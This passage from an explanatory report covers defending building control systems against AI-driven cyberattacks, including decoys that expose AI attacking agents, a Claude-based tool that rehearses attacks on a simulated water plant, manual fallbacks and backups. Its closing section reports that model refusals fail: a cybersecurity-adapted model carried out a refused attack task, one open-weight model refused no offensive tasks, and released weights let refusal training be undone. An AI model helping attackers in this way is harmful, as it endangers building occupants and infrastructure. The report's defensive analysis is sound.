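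CISA and its partners draw a similar conclusion about OT in general, calling the blanket use of security measures designed for IT "neither reasonable nor feasible" because OT has to stay available and safe.

Designers of AI defenders have begun to account for the damage that defensive actions can cause. *BlueSTAR* proposes scoring such systems on that damage, as well as on how far the attacker gets and how much the organisation's work suffers. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes AI agents that investigate an alarm and submit a structured report, while a separate file limits which changes the report can request. In a building, that file could let an agent ask to close an internet link but not to shut down a fan. Both designs are for company computer networks, so they would need testing on building equipment before being used there.

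### Decoys for AI attackers

Counter-AI measures are designed to mislead an attacking agent or make it reveal itself. Most use decoys, such as fake passwords, files and services, which legitimate users have no reason to access.

Booz Allen says that its strongest arrangement of decoys, which coordinated them and linked them to automatic containment, cut attackers' success by more than 95 percent. Sant-Miller describes the test in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* ("SI" here means AI). The firm ran automated attacks in a controlled environment, using several models and several kinds of supporting software, and gave each attack two hours. It counted an attack as successful if it gained full access, compromised the target or stole the targeted data. The firm compared a network without decoys with increasingly elaborate arrangements of them.

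The 95 percent figure is hard to interpret because Sant-Miller gives neither the number of runs nor the success rate without decoys. If attackers succeeded 80 percent of the time without decoys, a 95 percent cut would leave a success rate of 4 percent. Over 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though automatic containment might prevent many of those attempts. With a two-hour limit, a decoy could also count as a success merely by delaying an agent, and the Zero Energy runs took much longer than two hours. The account does not mention building controls.

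Booz Allen also uses the 95 percent figure to advertise its own counter-AI product, *Vellox Labs Guile*.

Academic tests support the general idea. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan decoys for 40 web applications with critical flaws. Once an attacker touched a decoy, the system sent all of the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 real applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, compromised 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs with the defence were valid. In another test on 20 new applications, ARTEX's successes fell from 15 to none.

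In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, its attack succeeded, but only against the copy. The defence therefore protects the real system only if it identifies the attacker in time. Planning the decoys typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 per application, so an owner could afford to protect a gateway's web page this way. A convincing copy of the equipment behind the gateway would be harder to build, because its temperatures would have to respond to commands.

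Ghifiardi tested whether decoys help after the owner has fixed the underlying weakness. A small AI model stole data in all 20 attempts when the test system leaked a password. It failed in all 20 attempts after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in another 20 with a decoy added. The decoy prevented no further thefts, but it let the system identify and block the attacker in 19 of its 20 attempts. Decoys might still prevent some thefts, because with only 20 attempts by one small model, the true success rate after the repair could be as high as 16 percent. But the result suggests owners should fix weak passwords and open connections before they buy decoys.

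In another of his tests, a legitimate AI agent used the decoy password instead of its own, and the system blocked the agent. Owners who let AI agents manage energy use or maintenance could have the same problem. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* proposes that AI agents carry verifiable identifiers when they contact critical infrastructure, which could help staff tell an authorised agent from an intruder.

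### Using Claude to rehearse attacks on a water plant

AI can also help defenders check whether a repair works. After an attack, they often receive only a written description of it. To test a new defence properly, they have to reproduce the attack, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, built an AI agent called ALOHA that uses Anthropic's Claude. A defender describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA reconstructs it and runs it against an offline copy of the target. The defenders then improve the protections and repeat the test.

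PNNL tested ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant, using an attack of more than 100 steps. PNNL says that defending against the attack took three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* claims only that reconstructing it took three hours instead of several weeks, and describes the saving as PNNL's estimate. The narrower claim is safer to quote because staff still have to design, install and check each repair.

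The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, so current models would probably do better. Anthropic acknowledges that this improvement also helps attackers. But defenders have an advantage because they can rehearse on an exact copy of their own equipment. Few building owners have such a copy, though a manufacturer of refrigeration controllers could build one and use it to check an update before sending it to hundreds of shops.

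### Limits that no network command can override

Some protections work even if an intruder controls every computer in the building. For example, a high-limit switch wired into the power supply of an electric duct heater cuts the power when the air gets too hot, whatever the controller commands. If the switch has a manual reset, nobody can restart the heater remotely.

Other limits are purely mechanical. A metal stop can prevent a fresh-air damper from closing completely, so the rooms always get some outside air. Owners can also protect a room's contents with an independent limit, such as a separate thermostat in a cold store that could cut power to the defrost heaters long before the food thawed.

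The owner has to check that a limit is independent of the controller's software. A technician can test a physical limit during routine maintenance by tripping it and confirming that the equipment stops even though the controller is still commanding it to run.

### Running the building by hand

A hand switch, which on many motors has manual, off and automatic positions, lets staff run a fan or pump without the controller. If the switch is wired directly to the motor starter, turning it to manual starts the motor even when the controller commands it to stop.

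If a site has N machines to run by hand, each visit takes m minutes, and somebody must visit each machine every h hours, the number of staff on each shift is

N × m / (60h).

If someone has to visit each air-handling unit for ten minutes every four hours, a hospital with 60 units would need 2.5 people, so in practice three on every shift, day and night. An office with six units would need one person for a quarter of the time.

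Isolation is less demanding, because the controllers keep working automatically without outside connections. In July 2026, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in several other countries published advice on isolating vital systems (CISA, 2026). NCSC-NZ's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) explains that isolation can contain an attack and let staff rebuild the affected systems safely. Under the joint advice, operators identify their vital systems and most important customers, then sort their networks by importance and trust, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026).

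SecurityWeek reports that CISA wants operators of critical infrastructure to be able to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or even months. This standard is reasonable for a hospital but high for an office, which can usually close. A building whose schedules run in the contractor's online service would not meet it, because the building would lose those schedules as soon as it was isolated.

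### Backups and rehearsed recovery

To restore a building system, staff need copies of the controllers' programs, set points and schedules. They also need a copy of the gateway's settings, which record what each Modbus register means. Without those settings, somebody would have to work out the registers' meanings again for every pump and meter.

At least one backup should be offline, for example on a disk that staff disconnect after each backup, because an intruder who controls the gateway could delete or alter copies on the same network. Staff should also keep several older versions, because an attacker who has been present for months may have changed the recent ones. Backups may not help if an attacker has locked the devices, as in the German office building, so important sites also need spare controllers.

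If a large building has 300 controllers and each takes 20 minutes to restore and check, five technicians would need 20 hours. At −20 °C, the apartment building in the earlier example would get too cold in half that time. A recovery plan therefore has to set the order of restoration, with heating in occupied rooms ahead of car-park lighting.

Some plans also depend on systems an attack would make unavailable. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell, notes that operators should look for recovery steps that need a licensing server or the business network. In a building, the configuration software might not start unless it can contact the manufacturer. The firm adds that CISA recommends drills as well as written plans.

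At NATO's Locked Shields exercise in April 2026, a large, realistic drill, 16 teams had to keep a power system running while attackers targeted it. The SANS Institute built the system with nearly 70 real industrial control devices (SANS Institute, 2026). Its announcement includes no data on whether participants later handled real attacks better.

A building owner can rehearse much more cheaply. On a mild day, staff could disconnect the gateway for an hour, run one air-handling unit by hand and restore one spare controller from the offline copy. The drill would show whether the manual switches work and whether the staff on duty can find them.

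### What AI developers can prevent

AI developers can try to stop attacks before they reach a building. They train models to refuse harmful requests, restrict access to the strongest cyber models, and ban customers who misuse them.

AI models' refusals to help with attacks are useful but unreliable. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a general OpenAI model refused an attack task, but a version adapted for cybersecurity carried it out. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In building controls, a request to change a BACnet set point looks the same whether it comes from a technician or an intruder, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless for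 maintenance.

Restricting access to a strong AI model gives defenders time to use it first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to such a model and, according to Medairy and Turner, found roughly 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month. These findings protect a building only when manufacturers fix the flaws and owners install the updates.

Restrictions on access to an AI model can also be brief. In August 2026 Z.ai limited its newer model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by mid-October the research group Epoch AI listed it as an open-weight model.

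Account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. Even then, they may come after an attacker has made a lot of progress. The Monterrey attacker's campaign relied on commercial models and lasted from December to February. Releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control and, as AISI notes, often lets users undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

These safeguards therefore protect only until an open-weight model becomes equally capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3's scores. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

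In six or seven months, an owner can take controllers off the internet, change default passwords and rehearse manual operation. But that is only about 4 percent of a controller's life if it lasts 15 years, so developers' safeguards cannot delay attackers until owners replace their old equipment.
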